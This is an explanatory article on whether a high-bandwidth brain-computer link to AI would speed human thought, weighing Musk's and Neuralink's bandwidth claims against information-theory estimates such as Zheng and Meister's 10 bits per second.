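# Would a high-bandwidth brain-computer link to a powerful AI speed up human thought?

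## What does it mean to say that a brain link would speed up thought?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity to control a machine, stimulates the brain to deliver information, or does both. Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, wants to use one to connect people to artificial intelligence because he thinks they exchange information with machines far too slowly. In a Chinese news item, 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he compares an AI communicating with people to a person talking to a tree. Critics reply that speaking and typing already keep up with what people have to say, and Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, suggest that Musk could just use a telephone.

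A brain link here means a high-bandwidth brain-computer interface (BCI) that connects a healthy person to a powerful AI. Whether it would speed up thought depends a good deal on what "bandwidth" and "thought" mean, and both words have several senses that are easy to confuse.

### How a brain-computer interface works

Specialists disagree about what counts as a brain-computer interface. Wolpaw's *Brain computer interfaces* describes a system that measures central nervous system activity and converts it into artificial output, while the user watches the result and adjusts. This covers only signals leaving the brain. *An application-based taxonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2025), by Jacob Robinson and colleagues, proposes a wider definition, quoted in the trade publication Neurotech Reports, that also includes devices that stimulate the brain based on a computation, with or without surgery.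 The wider definition suits a brain link, which would have to carry information both ways.

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode within a fraction of a millimetre of a neuron can record them. An electrode on the scalp, as in electroencephalography (EEG), records only the blurred sum of the electrical activity of very many neurons through the skull. Neither recording contains words or intentions in a form that anyone could read directly, so software called a decoder converts the recorded activity into text, speech or movement commands.

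A recent speech implant shows how the parts of a brain link work together. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control muscles, which had left him paralysed and very hard to understand. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to say a sentence, the electrodes record the activity of the neurons there. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the recordings into probabilities for the sounds of English. A language model then looks for the most likely string of words, from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and the words appear on a screen.

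The man has to compose the sentence himself before any of this starts. The electrodes pick up attempted speech, the brain activity that would ordinarily move his lips, tongue and jaw.

Stimulation sends signals from the device into the brain. The device passes small currents through its electrodes, nearby neurons fire, and the person may notice a flash of light or a touch on the hand. It is much harder to determine how much knowledge stimulation could put into a brain than whether it can make a person feel something.

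### Bits, and why English has so few of them

Both sides of the dispute compare a person with a cable using bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of a thing and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. If each question splits the remaining possibilities in half, one answer can separate 2 things, two answers 4, ten answers 1,024, and twenty answers 1,048,576. Picking out one thing from about a million therefore takes 20 bits. In general, a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits.

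Bad questions earn less. "Is it the Eiffel Tower?" will nearly always get a no, and the guesser learns almost nothing from hearing it. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a no that was 99% certain is worth about 0.014 bits, while the rare yes is worth 6.6. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the average, which is called the entropy:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

For the Eiffel Tower question H comes to 0.08 bits, against a full bit for a question that could go either way.

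Many characters in written English carry little information because readers can predict them from the preceding text. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.76 bits. But a "q" is usually followed by a "u", and after "the room was not very lig" hardly anyone needs to see the next two letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured this effect in his 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. A volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and learned the right answer after each miss. In one passage of 129 characters, the first guess was right 89 times, and most of the misses came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the sentence could still go several ways.

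Shannon then replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash. An identical twin of the guesser could restore the passage, since the twin would make the same correct guess at each dash. The dashes and remaining letters therefore hold all the information in the passage. In a longer experiment, the volunteer kept guessing until the right letter came up, and Shannon used the number of guesses to calculate limits on the entropy. With 100 letters of context, it lay between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and the usual round figure is 1.

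Language models, which are trained by playing more or less this game, have since supported the estimate. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran one on 925 short stories from Reddit and got a result equivalent to roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, also got a figure within Shannon's limits at 100 characters of context. But they found that in many kinds of text the figure keeps falling slowly as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, and that poems are harder to predict than encyclopaedia pages. One bit per character is therefore a convenient average that is probably too high for a long document.

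Entropy also doesn't measure importance. A string of random letters has nearly five times as much entropy per character as a love letter, and the answer to a marriage proposal has at most one bit of entropy if it can only be yes or no.

Zheng and Meister apply the same accounting to behaviour. They count a typist's choice of key, because a different key would produce a different text, but not how hard the finger lands or whether the typist yawns. The result is throughput, the rate at which a person makes choices that change the outcome of a task, which they estimate at about 10 bits per second for people in general.

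### Three quantities that all go by the name of bandwidth

Implants handle far more than 10 bits per second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that anyone who concludes from this that implants could free people from a bottleneck is using one word in three senses.

Engineers often use "bandwidth" to mean interface capacity, the amount of neural signal a device can record or deliver per second, whether or not the signal means anything to the user. Neuralink published figures for its N1 implant when it asked programmers for help compressing the data. The implant has 1,024 electrodes and takes 20,000 samples a second from each, at 10 bits a sample, which comes to about 200 megabits per second. Its radio can send about 1 megabit per second. An electrode that records only noise adds as much to the 200 megabits as one beside an active neuron.

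"Bandwidth" can also refer to the number of neural states that a decoder can tell apart in a second. More electrodes increase this number, with diminishing returns. In the model of scalp recording in *Information Capacity of EEG* (2025), the recoverable information rises steeply at first and then levels off at around 64 to 128 electrodes, because neighbouring electrodes mostly pick up the same signal. Cleaner signals help more than extra sensors in this model. Measurements suggest a slightly larger benefit from extra electrodes. *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) reports on a system that uses scalp recordings to identify which of many targets a person is looking at. Going from the sparsest electrode layout to the densest raised the system's best rate by 29%, from 376 to 485 bits per minute.

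The information a person means to convey, or can take in, can be far less than what a decoder can distinguish, as the same EEG experiment shows. The system reached 61 bits per second counting only the time when a target was stimulating the eye. In actual use, the person has to move their gaze between targets, and the best rate was the 485 bits per minute just mentioned, or about 8 per second. Speech implants show a similar drop from signal to message. The man in the study by Card and colleagues averaged 56 words a minute through 256 electrodes, which is roughly 5 bits per second at one bit per character.

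A better device might avoid the delay caused by eye movements, but Jiang points to an obstacle that would remain. A word can be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and the person may then reject it. The brain can also prepare an action that never happens. A decoder that detected all of these could output more, but the person would still need to decide which of them to endorse.

Jiang accepts that reliably recovering even a slow stream of intentions may take a vastly faster stream of recordings, because the intentions are buried in noisy activity spread across the brain. But Jiang claims that a thousandfold rise in interface capacity need not bring anything close to a thousandfold rise in what a person can express. Jiang argues this without testing it in a new experiment, and leaves open the possibility that plans or meanings run through the head faster than behaviour ever shows,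 which would make the case for a brain link much stronger.

### Four things "faster thought" could mean

Suppose a link did raise the rate of meaningful exchange. Several different improvements could still go under the name of faster thought:

- People might express themselves faster, so that an idea they already have reaches a screen or another person sooner.
- They might take things in faster, and absorb a report in less time than it now takes to read.
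- They might reason faster inside their own heads, reaching the same conclusion from the same facts in fewer seconds.
- A person and a machine together might get results faster, even if the person thinks at the old pace.

A device can do one of these without doing the others. The speech implant lets a paralysed man express himself much faster than he could without it, but nobody has suggested that he now reasons more quickly. A pocket calculator speeds up the joint result by doing the arithmetic for the person. That counts as faster human thought only if we regard the machine as part of the thinker, as some people propose for AI.

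The differences show up in an ordinary exchange with an AI system. Suppose a tenant is deciding whether to sign a lease and has asked an AI to go through it. She reads the answer, then has to understand it and see what the break clause would commit her to. She works out whether that matters, given that she may change jobs next year. Then she puts her next question into words, types it, and waits for the reply, which starts the cycle again.

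A link that only transmitted information faster would shorten the time spent sending it, and perhaps some of the time spent taking it in. More ambitious proposals involve other steps. Reading thoughts before they become words would remove the need to put them into words, writing knowledge directly into the brain would remove some of the work of understanding it, and an AI that worked as part of the brain might do some of the reasoning.

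### How much a faster channel can help

Computer engineers met the same problem long ago, when they wanted to know what a whole program gains if only one part of it runs faster. The answer is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let f be the share of the total time that goes on the channel, meaning on getting information into and out of the person, and let k be how many times faster the channel becomes. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

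S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

The term (1 − f) is the time that the new channel does not affect, and f/k is the time the rest takes once the channel has sped it up.

Suppose the tenant's cycle takes ten minutes and the channel accounts for two of them, so f is 0.2. Doubling the channel's speed saves one minute, which makes S 1.11. An infinitely fast channel saves both minutes and makes S 1.25, the most that a faster channel can achieve. In general, the maximum S is 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when the channel takes half the time and 10 when it takes nine-tenths.

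Much of the dispute is about the size of f. A task is channel-limited when getting information into or out of the person mainly sets its pace, and thought-limited when understanding, deciding and working things out do. The same task can differ between people. Writing a short email is thought-limited for most people, who can dictate it, but heavily channel-limited for someone who can only pick out letters with their eyes. So the success of implants in paralysed patients does not by itself predict much about healthy users.

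Measuring f is harder than defining it. People often plan the end of a sentence while typing the beginning, so two minutes of typing can include some thinking, and removing the typing would then save less than two minutes. Reading is even harder to divide, because eye movement and understanding happen together and can't be timed separately. The formula also assumes that the task stays the same, but someone with a much faster channel might work differently, for example by trying twenty half-formed questions instead of composing one careful one.

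The channel's share of the time, f, also changes as AI improves. Suppose the tenant spends three of her ten minutes waiting, five thinking and two using the channel. If a faster AI removed the wait, the cycle would take seven minutes, f would rise to 0.29, and the ceiling on S would go from 1.25 to 1.4. If the AI then took over four of the five minutes of thinking, three minutes would be left, two of them spent on the channel, and a perfect link could triple her speed. A brain link looks most attractive in this last case, but it still saves her the same two minutes, and the AI is doing most of the thinking.

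## Why do some people think communication, not thinking, holds humans back?

People have complained almost since computers were invented that humans are too slow for them. Those who want a brain link believe that communicating with machines already takes up a large share of the time people spend working with them, and that better AI will increase that share.

### From Licklider to Merge Labs

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had defined the noise level the same way, so he spent several hours calculating comparable figures, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

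By Amdahl's law, a machine that did all of this preparation instantly would have made Licklider up to 6.7 times faster. Searching, plotting and calculating had used up his time, and he proposed giving those jobs to the computer. Although he called people "narrow-band devices" and hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly", he wasn't proposing to connect anything to his neurons.

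Elon Musk thinks people are held back by how slowly they exchange information with computers. At the Code Conference in 2016, according to the technology site Digital Trends, he said that phones and the internet have already made people into cyborgs, but that they are "I/O bound – particularly output bound", where I/O means input and output. That September, he spoke to Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), Musk describes a person's email, phone and applications as a "digital tertiary self", a third layer on top of the limbic system, which he treats as the seat of instinct, and the cortex, which does the thinking. He considers people "bandwidth limited" between the cortex and the digital layer, and says a better connection would turn them into an "AI human symbiote". Musk also agreed when Altman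 said, "Humans are so slow".

Musk founded Neuralink the same year, and the company has had both medical aims and much larger ones ever since. *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk and Neuralink, 2019), the company's white paper, is about restoring movement and sensation and treating neurological disorders. It attributes the slow adoption of earlier implants partly to their small number of electrodes. Scientific American reported at the time that Neuralink first wanted to let people with quadriplegia control a computer or phone. Musk described the larger aim as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" in a 2018 television interview, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*, and thought it would take about a decade to achieve.

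The fullest account of Musk's idea is Tim Urban's 2017 essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, published on his blog, Wait But Why. Urban interviewed Musk and the Neuralink team. He was enthusiastic about the idea but admitted that he kept losing his understanding of it. Musk told him that people without disabilities might be using the technology in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027.

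Facebook had a more modest plan. At its developer conference in April 2017, it announced a project to let people type 100 words a minute straight from the brain, without surgery. A very good typist can reach that speed on a keyboard, and it amounts to about 9 bits per second at one bit per character. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Wait But Why that he would be disappointed if there were no progress towards "thinking things to computers" in 25 years. Facebook gave up on a headset for the project in 2021.

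Altman co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company, in a personal capacity, and OpenAI, the AI company he runs, has invested in it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence, using devices with "much higher bandwidth". According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, only Neuralink has more money among American efforts, but Merge Labs is still at an early stage of research.

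OpenAI's reasoning differs a little from Musk's. In its announcement, OpenAI stresses that computers become more useful whenever people can express their intentions more directly, and it expects AI to interpret those intentions from "limited and noisy signals". AI that is good at guessing what someone wants needs less data from them, so it could reduce the need for bandwidth as well as make a link work better.

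Musk repeated his case in a September 2026 interview with Chinese state television. According to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, he added that faster human communication would better align machines with people. He also acknowledged that existing devices fall far short of the link he wants.

### The case for a wider channel

Musk and Urban never set the argument out in numbered steps, but it goes roughly like this:

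1. A thought contains more than the words people use to express it.
2. Putting the thought into words compresses it, and some of the detail is lost for good.
3. Fingers and mouths are slow at sending even the words.
4. Machines exchange data about a trillion times faster than people do.
5. A much wider channel between brain and machine would therefore remove the limit on what people can do with AI.

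To illustrate how speech loses detail, Musk told Wait But Why that he can picture a bouquet of flowers clearly but would need a lot of words to give anyone even a rough idea of it. Urban's example is a horror film. A viewer who comes away with a very particular impression calls the film "creepy", and the listener fills in the word with memories of other films. Musk compares this to lossy compression, which shrinks a computer file by discarding some of its data. The speaker packs a concept into a few syllables, and the listener unpacks them while guessing what the speaker meant. If both people had brain interfaces, he thinks, they could exchange the concept itself.

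Someone who can't describe a bouquet in words can still recognise it, though. An AI could draw two bouquets and have her pick the one closer to what she has in mind. After 20 rounds she would have sent only 20 bits, but as in Twenty Questions, her choices could in principle single out one bouquet in about a million. This works only if the AI is good at choosing what to show her, but it means that conveying a detailed picture doesn't always require a high-bandwidth link.

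Urban's best example is an animated short by Felix Colgrave, which took two years to make. Urban wonders how much of that time Colgrave spent dreaming up the film, and how much he spent getting it from his head into the software. If the second part took 90% of the time, a perfect link would have cut two years to about ten weeks. If it took half, the film would still have needed a year. Drawing frames by hand is slow, so this example is much more convincing than writing an email. But it assumes that Colgrave had the finished film in his head before he drew it. Whether thoughts exist in a form that a device could send is a separate problem. Licklider's remedy would also help, since a machine that drew most of the frames would save much of the same time.

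People also take in information faster than they can put it out, which supports Musk's view. A person can take in a whole screen at a glance but has to respond through a keyboard. Musk points out that phones have made this worse, because people who used to type with ten fingers now type with two thumbs. Listeners can also often follow speech faster than people produce it. In *Transcript for Elon Musk* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024), Musk says he usually plays recordings at one and a half times normal speed, or at double speed if he is paying attention. But that is only a factor of about two, and the speaker may have been slow because he was working out what to say next.

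Urban makes a broader argument from human history. A baby from 50,000 BC, raised today, would grow into an ordinary modern adult. Since the brain has hardly changed, the difference between then and now must come from what people have passed on to one another. Each big improvement in communication (language, writing, printing) led to a burst of invention. On this view, communication has always been the bottleneck, and a brain link is the next improvement.

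The history of writing and printing is more persuasive about the value of communication in general than about the value of more bits per second. Urban notes that printing machines went from about 25 pages an hour in Gutenberg's time to 2,400 by the early nineteenth century. Printing let an author reach more people, but it didn't make anyone read a hundred times faster. Writing let knowledge outlive the person who had it. A brain link would instead raise the rate at which one person exchanges information with one machine, and we can't infer much from writing or printing about what that would achieve.

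Musk also sees a benefit in a narrow channel. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people who can say only a few things may have to work out what matters most. He expects a faster link to make them much more verbose, as programmers became when memory got cheap. His first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory and he thought about every byte, whereas a phone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes. He would still rather have the bigger computer. But if much of the extra data is padding, sending a thousand times more bits would increase what people tell the machine by far less.

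### A racing engine on bicycle wheels

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, has a comparison that supports the first half of Musk's argument. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an "embodiment factor", which is how much a thing can compute divided by how much it can communicate:

embodiment factor = compute power / communication bandwidth

Lawrence compares how fast computers and people calculate with how fast they can communicate. He estimates that a desktop computer does about 10 billion calculations per second and can send about 1 billion bits per second, a ratio of 10. For a person, he estimates about 10¹⁸ calculations per second, based on the computing power needed to simulate a brain, and about 100 bits per second, a ratio of 10¹⁶. A person can therefore share almost none of what their brain works out, while a computer can share a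 good part of its results. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine in a car with tyres as narrow as a bicycle's.

Lawrence uses the ratio to explain what human intelligence is like, not to recommend implants. If people can send very little, they have to think hard about what to send and model the person who will receive it. He illustrates this with a scene the screenwriter Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He knows that her mother has been seriously ill. He goes into the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realises that he knows. Hardly any information passes between them, but it is enough because each already knows so much about the other, much as Shannon's identical twin could restore a passage from a few letters and a row of dashes.

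The scene makes it harder to say how much a narrow channel limits communication. Musk makes nearly the same point about internet memes, which can convey a whole set of ideas in one picture to someone who already knows the template. An AI that knew its user well might likewise need only a few words from them, but it would first have to get to know them.

The ratio of 10¹⁶ is also weaker evidence for a bottleneck than it looks. The top of the fraction includes everything the brain does, such as keeping the body upright and finding the edges of objects, while the bottom includes only what the person says or reads. A chess program may examine a billion positions before it plays a move, yet the move carries at most about 5 bits, because there are usually about 30 legal moves. A faster internet connection wouldn't make the program play any better, because the move is all anyone needs from it. The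 embodiment factor would be 10¹⁶ whether the brain does a vast amount of work to reach a few conclusions or has a backlog of finished thoughts that it can't communicate fast enough.

### What Musk's numbers measure

Musk has given two very different figures for human communication. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a person averages less than one bit per second. He said that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models work with, typically a short word or part of a longer one. At one bit per character, most tokens carry several bits.

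Even so, he is roughly right. Suppose someone speaks and writes 16,000 words in a day. At 5.4 characters per word, including the space, and one bit per character, that is 86,400 bits, or 1 bit per second averaged over 24 hours.

But at 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, those 16,000 words take only about 107 minutes. While she is talking, her rate is 13.5 bits per second. For the other 22 hours she is asleep, listening to someone else, or silent because she has nothing to say. Those hours are the main reason the daily average is low, so the average reflects how much people choose to say and doesn't show that they can't say more. Musk could reply that people would say more if communicating took less effort. Perhaps they would, but the number of words they say now isn't evidence of that.

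His 2026 figure, a peak of about 100 bits per second, is more useful, because a channel can only be a bottleneck when it is running at its maximum rate. The figure is high compared with Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, though Lawrence's table also uses 100, rounded up from an estimate of 60 for talking or reading. But even a peak doesn't prove Musk right. Someone talking as fast as she can may be limited by how fast she can move her tongue or by how fast she can think of the next sentence. To show that her tongue is the limit, we would need to know that she had the next sentence ready before she could say it.

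Using an average instead of a peak also changes how far people appear to lag behind machines. In the table, "terabits" means trillions of bits.

| Where the figures come from | People | Machines | Machines are faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, 2017 | about 100 bits per second | about 1 billion bits per second | 10 million times |
| Musk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | under 1 bit per second, averaged over a day | terabits per second | over a trillion times |
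| Lawrence (2026), slides for a talk | 2,000 bits per minute | 600 billion bits per minute | 300 million times |
| Musk in Securities Times, 2026 | about 100 bits per second, at peak | a trillion bits per second | 10 billion times |

The trillion-fold gap comes from dividing a machine's working speed by a human average that includes sleep. With Musk's own figure for peak human output, the gap is a hundred times smaller, though still enormous. The two figures also measure different things. A trillion bits per second is how much data a connection can carry, whatever the data means, while the human figure covers only what the person chose to say. If we counted people the way Musk counts machines, someone on a video call would be sending several million bits per second, most of them describing the background.

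The machine's speed also has little effect on whether the person is held back. If someone needs two minutes to type a question, a computer that can receive a trillion bits per second instead of a billion won't shorten that time.

The body may not restrict human output as much as the argument assumes, either. The implant company Paradromics takes 14 major joint groups, allows each of them ten positions, and updates them ten times a second. Describing the resulting posture takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. Nobody could choose all those positions independently, since the joints constrain one another and people have to stay standing. But Paradromics cites the gap between what the body can do and what the mind has been shown to process as a reason to doubt stories that "assume humans are I/O-limited". The company is testing its own brain implant in a clinical study, so it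 had good reason to argue the opposite.

Musk's targets are far above any of these rates. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in about five years. At one bit per character, that is a million characters, or roughly one long novel, every second. Nobody has that much to say in words, so if a person could fill such a link, it would have to be with images, feelings or half-formed plans. The argument for the link then depends on the mind containing that much to send.

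A graph in the Wait But Why essay, based on data gathered by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, puts thinking at 30 bits per second. That is little more than twice the 13.5 bits per second of ordinary speech, though Urban presents it as evidence that people think much faster than they can communicate. It is also well below the 100 bits per second that Musk now gives as the human peak. These figures come from different ways of counting, so they can't settle whether thought is faster than speech, but they make it hard to see where an improvement of many orders of magnitude would come from.

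Urban raised a related worry with Musk, that even with a whole-brain interface, people would still think far more slowly than computers. Musk agreed that a link wouldn't solve every problem, but said raising the bandwidth by orders of magnitude would make things better and was "directionally correct".

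## How many bits per second do people take in and put out?

Musk's two figures for human communication differ by a factor of at least a hundred, so they are a poor guide to how much a brain link could help. The most systematic attempt at a better number is a survey by Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, and his graduate student Jieyu Zheng, published in Neuron in December 2024. According to The New York Times (2024), Meister wanted to tell an introductory class how fast information flows through the nervous system, and found that nobody had worked it out. He and Zheng collected nearly a century of laboratory experiments, along with typing data and competition records. They concluded that people act on about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion.

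### The typist

Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. They allow 5 characters to a word and 1 bit to a character, so the typist's throughput is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says the typist could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which again makes about 10 bits.

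Ten random letters would carry about 47 bits, or 4.7 bits each. But skilled typists rely on the patterns of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters, so multiplying their normal speed by 4.7 bits per letter would overstate their output rate.

The figure of 10 bits per second depends on the estimate of 1 bit per character. Shannon's limits of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character give a range of 6 to 13 bits per second for the same typist. That typist's 120 words a minute is also unusually fast. The 168,000 volunteers in the Finnish study that supplied the typing speeds averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second, so most people at a keyboard produce less than half of the 10 bits per second.

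### Cards, cubes and video games

Zheng and Meister applied the same method to tasks very different from typing. They estimated how many possibilities a person had to choose among or tell apart, took the logarithm to get bits, and divided by the time. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion possible positions, or 2⁶⁵. The speedcuber Tommy Cherry looked at a scrambled cube for about 5.5 seconds, then put on a blindfold and solved it. He had to know which of the 2⁶⁵ positions he had seen, so he took in 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds.

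| Task | How Zheng and Meister get the figure | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | The record holder studied zeros and ones for 5 minutes and recalled 1,467 | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | Bits in the choice, divided by the reaction time | about 5 |
| Tetris | 36 possible placements for a piece, 3 to 4 pieces a second | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
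| StarCraft, a fast strategy video game | Up to 1,000 actions a minute at an assumed 1 bit each | 10 in the main table, 16.7 in the appendix |
| Moving the hand between targets | Difficulty of the movement in bits, divided by its duration | 10 to 12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 2⁶⁵ positions, 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute, 5 characters a word, 1 bit a character | about 13 |
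| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 2²²⁶ possible orders, 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance, 200 to 250 milliseconds per glance, 1 bit a letter | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising drawings | Most viewers could name two objects after seeing 16 for half a second | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Syllables per second times bits per syllable | 39 |

The Tetris and StarCraft figures are less reliable than some of the others. The inputs for Tetris give 16 to 21 bits per second, not 7, because a choice among 36 placements carries log₂ 36, or 5.2 bits, and players place 3 to 4 pieces a second. (Multiplying 36 by the number of pieces per second before taking the logarithm does give about 7, which may be what happened.) Even 16 to 21 is an upper limit, since it treats every placement as equally likely and a good player would never consider most of them. For StarCraft,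 Zheng and Meister used the typist's 1 bit per character. They think this is on the high side, because players press the same few keys repeatedly. But players also use a mouse, and a click that picks out one place on a large map could carry several bits.

The figures above 20 all come from looser ways of counting. A card memoriser has to show that she took in the order of the pack by recalling it, but nobody checks that a reader took in every letter. The range of 28 to 45 also implies reading 336 to 540 words a minute. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give 238 as the usual pace for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. In the drawing experiment, each object counts for 10 bits because the viewer had about 1,000 common nouns to choose from, so naming two in half a second gives 40 bits per second. But the half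 second covers only the time the drawings were on the screen, and viewers presumably kept working out what they had seen afterwards.

### Why speech gets two different figures

Speech carries about 13 bits per second by one of the survey's calculations and 39 by another. The lower figure assumes 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for narrating an instructional presentation, with 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character, as in the typing example.

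The figure of 39 bits per second comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), who analysed recordings of 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They multiplied the number of syllables spoken per second by the average information in a syllable. Languages that were spoken faster carried less information per syllable, so the product stayed close to 39. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain holds speech sounds in memory, gives an average speed across languages of around 6 syllables per second, which would mean about 6.5 bits per syllable.

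English averages roughly one and a half syllables per word, so the narrator at 160 words a minute produces about 4 syllables a second, at 3.3 bits each. People in the 17-language study spoke about one and a half times as fast, and each of their syllables was counted as about twice as many bits. Only the difference in pace reflects faster communication. The study's figure per syllable is higher because its method doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. Someone who has followed a sentence from the beginning can predict the next syllable much better than the method assumes, and Zheng and Meister note that Coupé and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate is lower.

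When speech and typing are counted the same way, the narrator at 160 words a minute is only a third faster than the typist at 120, though about three times as fast as the average volunteer in the Finnish study. The figures of 39 bits per second for speech and 10 for typing make speaking look four times as fast because they were counted differently.

### Hick's and Fitts's laws

The figures for reactions and hand movements go back to the early 1950s, when psychologists first tried out Shannon's theory on people. In 1952 William Hick sat volunteers in front of up to ten lamps, which flashed in random order, and had them press the matching key each time. The more lamps there were, the longer people took, but each doubling of the number of lamps added the same amount of time. This is Hick's law:

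T = a + b log₂ N

Here N is the number of lamps, a is the time to notice a light and press any key, and b is the extra time per bit. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment the next year and got the same straight line when he measured the choices in bits. At 5 bits per second, b is a fifth of a second, so going from two lamps to four, or from four to eight, adds that much time.

Paul Fitts did something similar for movement in 1954. His volunteers moved a hand back and forth between two targets as fast as they could without missing. He defined the difficulty of a movement as log₂(2D/W) bits, where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Hitting a target 2 centimetres wide from 16 centimetres away is a 4-bit movement, and doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. He found that movement time increases linearly with difficulty, which is now called Fitts's law. At their best,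 practised volunteers managed 10 to 12 bits per second in all four of his tasks. Interface designers use both laws to predict how long simple computer tasks will take people, as *Interactive Inference* (2025) explains.

Both laws suggest that people process information at a fixed rate however hard the task is. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found instead that the rate varied with how predictable the task was when 11 people followed a moving target with a joystick. A person can follow a predictable target mostly from memory, so Lam and Zénon counted only the information in the target's unexpected movements that showed up in the hand's movements about a quarter of a second later. The rate ran from about 1 bit per second for the most predictable target to about 12 for the least predictable. People apparently put in only as much effort as the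 task makes worthwhile. If so, 10 bits per second is closer to a ceiling than to a constant pace, and someone who produces 2 bits per second may just have an easy task.

### Eleven arrows a second

*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) reports a lower figure, 3 to 4 bits per second, for cognitive control, the mental process that selects what to attend to and sorts out conflicting information. Thirty people saw one, three or five arrows and reported which way most of them pointed. The arrows stayed on screen for a quarter of a second to two seconds before a set of diamonds replaced them. When all five arrows pointed the same way, people were right about 96% of the time after a quarter of a second. When three pointed one way and two the other, they were right 56% of the time after a quarter of a second, barely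 better than guessing, and only 75% of the time after two seconds.

In the model that fitted these results best, people check a random group of arrows just big enough to form a majority, and start again if those arrows don't all point the same way. With five arrows split three to two, someone working this way would check 30 arrows on average, counting repeats. Wu and colleagues used the accuracy in every condition to estimate the average person's capacity at 3.45 bits per second.

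The score of 3.45 isn't comparable with the typist's 10, because Wu and colleagues define capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of arrows a person can check in a second. A score of 3.45 therefore means 2^3.45, or about 11 arrows. Someone who could check 22 arrows a second would be twice as fast but would score only 4.45. If each arrow checked counted as one bit, the average would be 11 bits per second. If only the final answer counted, the average would be at most 1 or 2 bits per second, since left or right is a single bit and people took 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to respond. Wu and colleagues predicted that other kinds of mental work would fall in the same range, but they didn't test any.

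### What counts as information

Zheng and Meister decide what to count by looking at the task. Their formula for the information in a person's behaviour is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, or how hard they are to predict for someone who knows nothing about the situation. H(A|C) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the context C, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far. Subtracting H(A|C) from H(A) removes the noise. If a typist makes no mistakes, the manuscript determines which key comes next, so her choice of keys adds nothing to H(A|C) and all of its entropy counts as signal. Whether she strikes a key after 91 milliseconds or 92 doesn't depend on the manuscript, so it doesn't count.

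A person's information rate has no single right value unless a task is specified, because the task determines which differences in behaviour matter. Zheng and Meister give the example of someone scratching a toe. An observer who records the movement to the nearest centimetre will find only a few possible positions, but one who records it to the nearest micron will find a huge number, so the entropy goes up even though the person is doing exactly the same thing.

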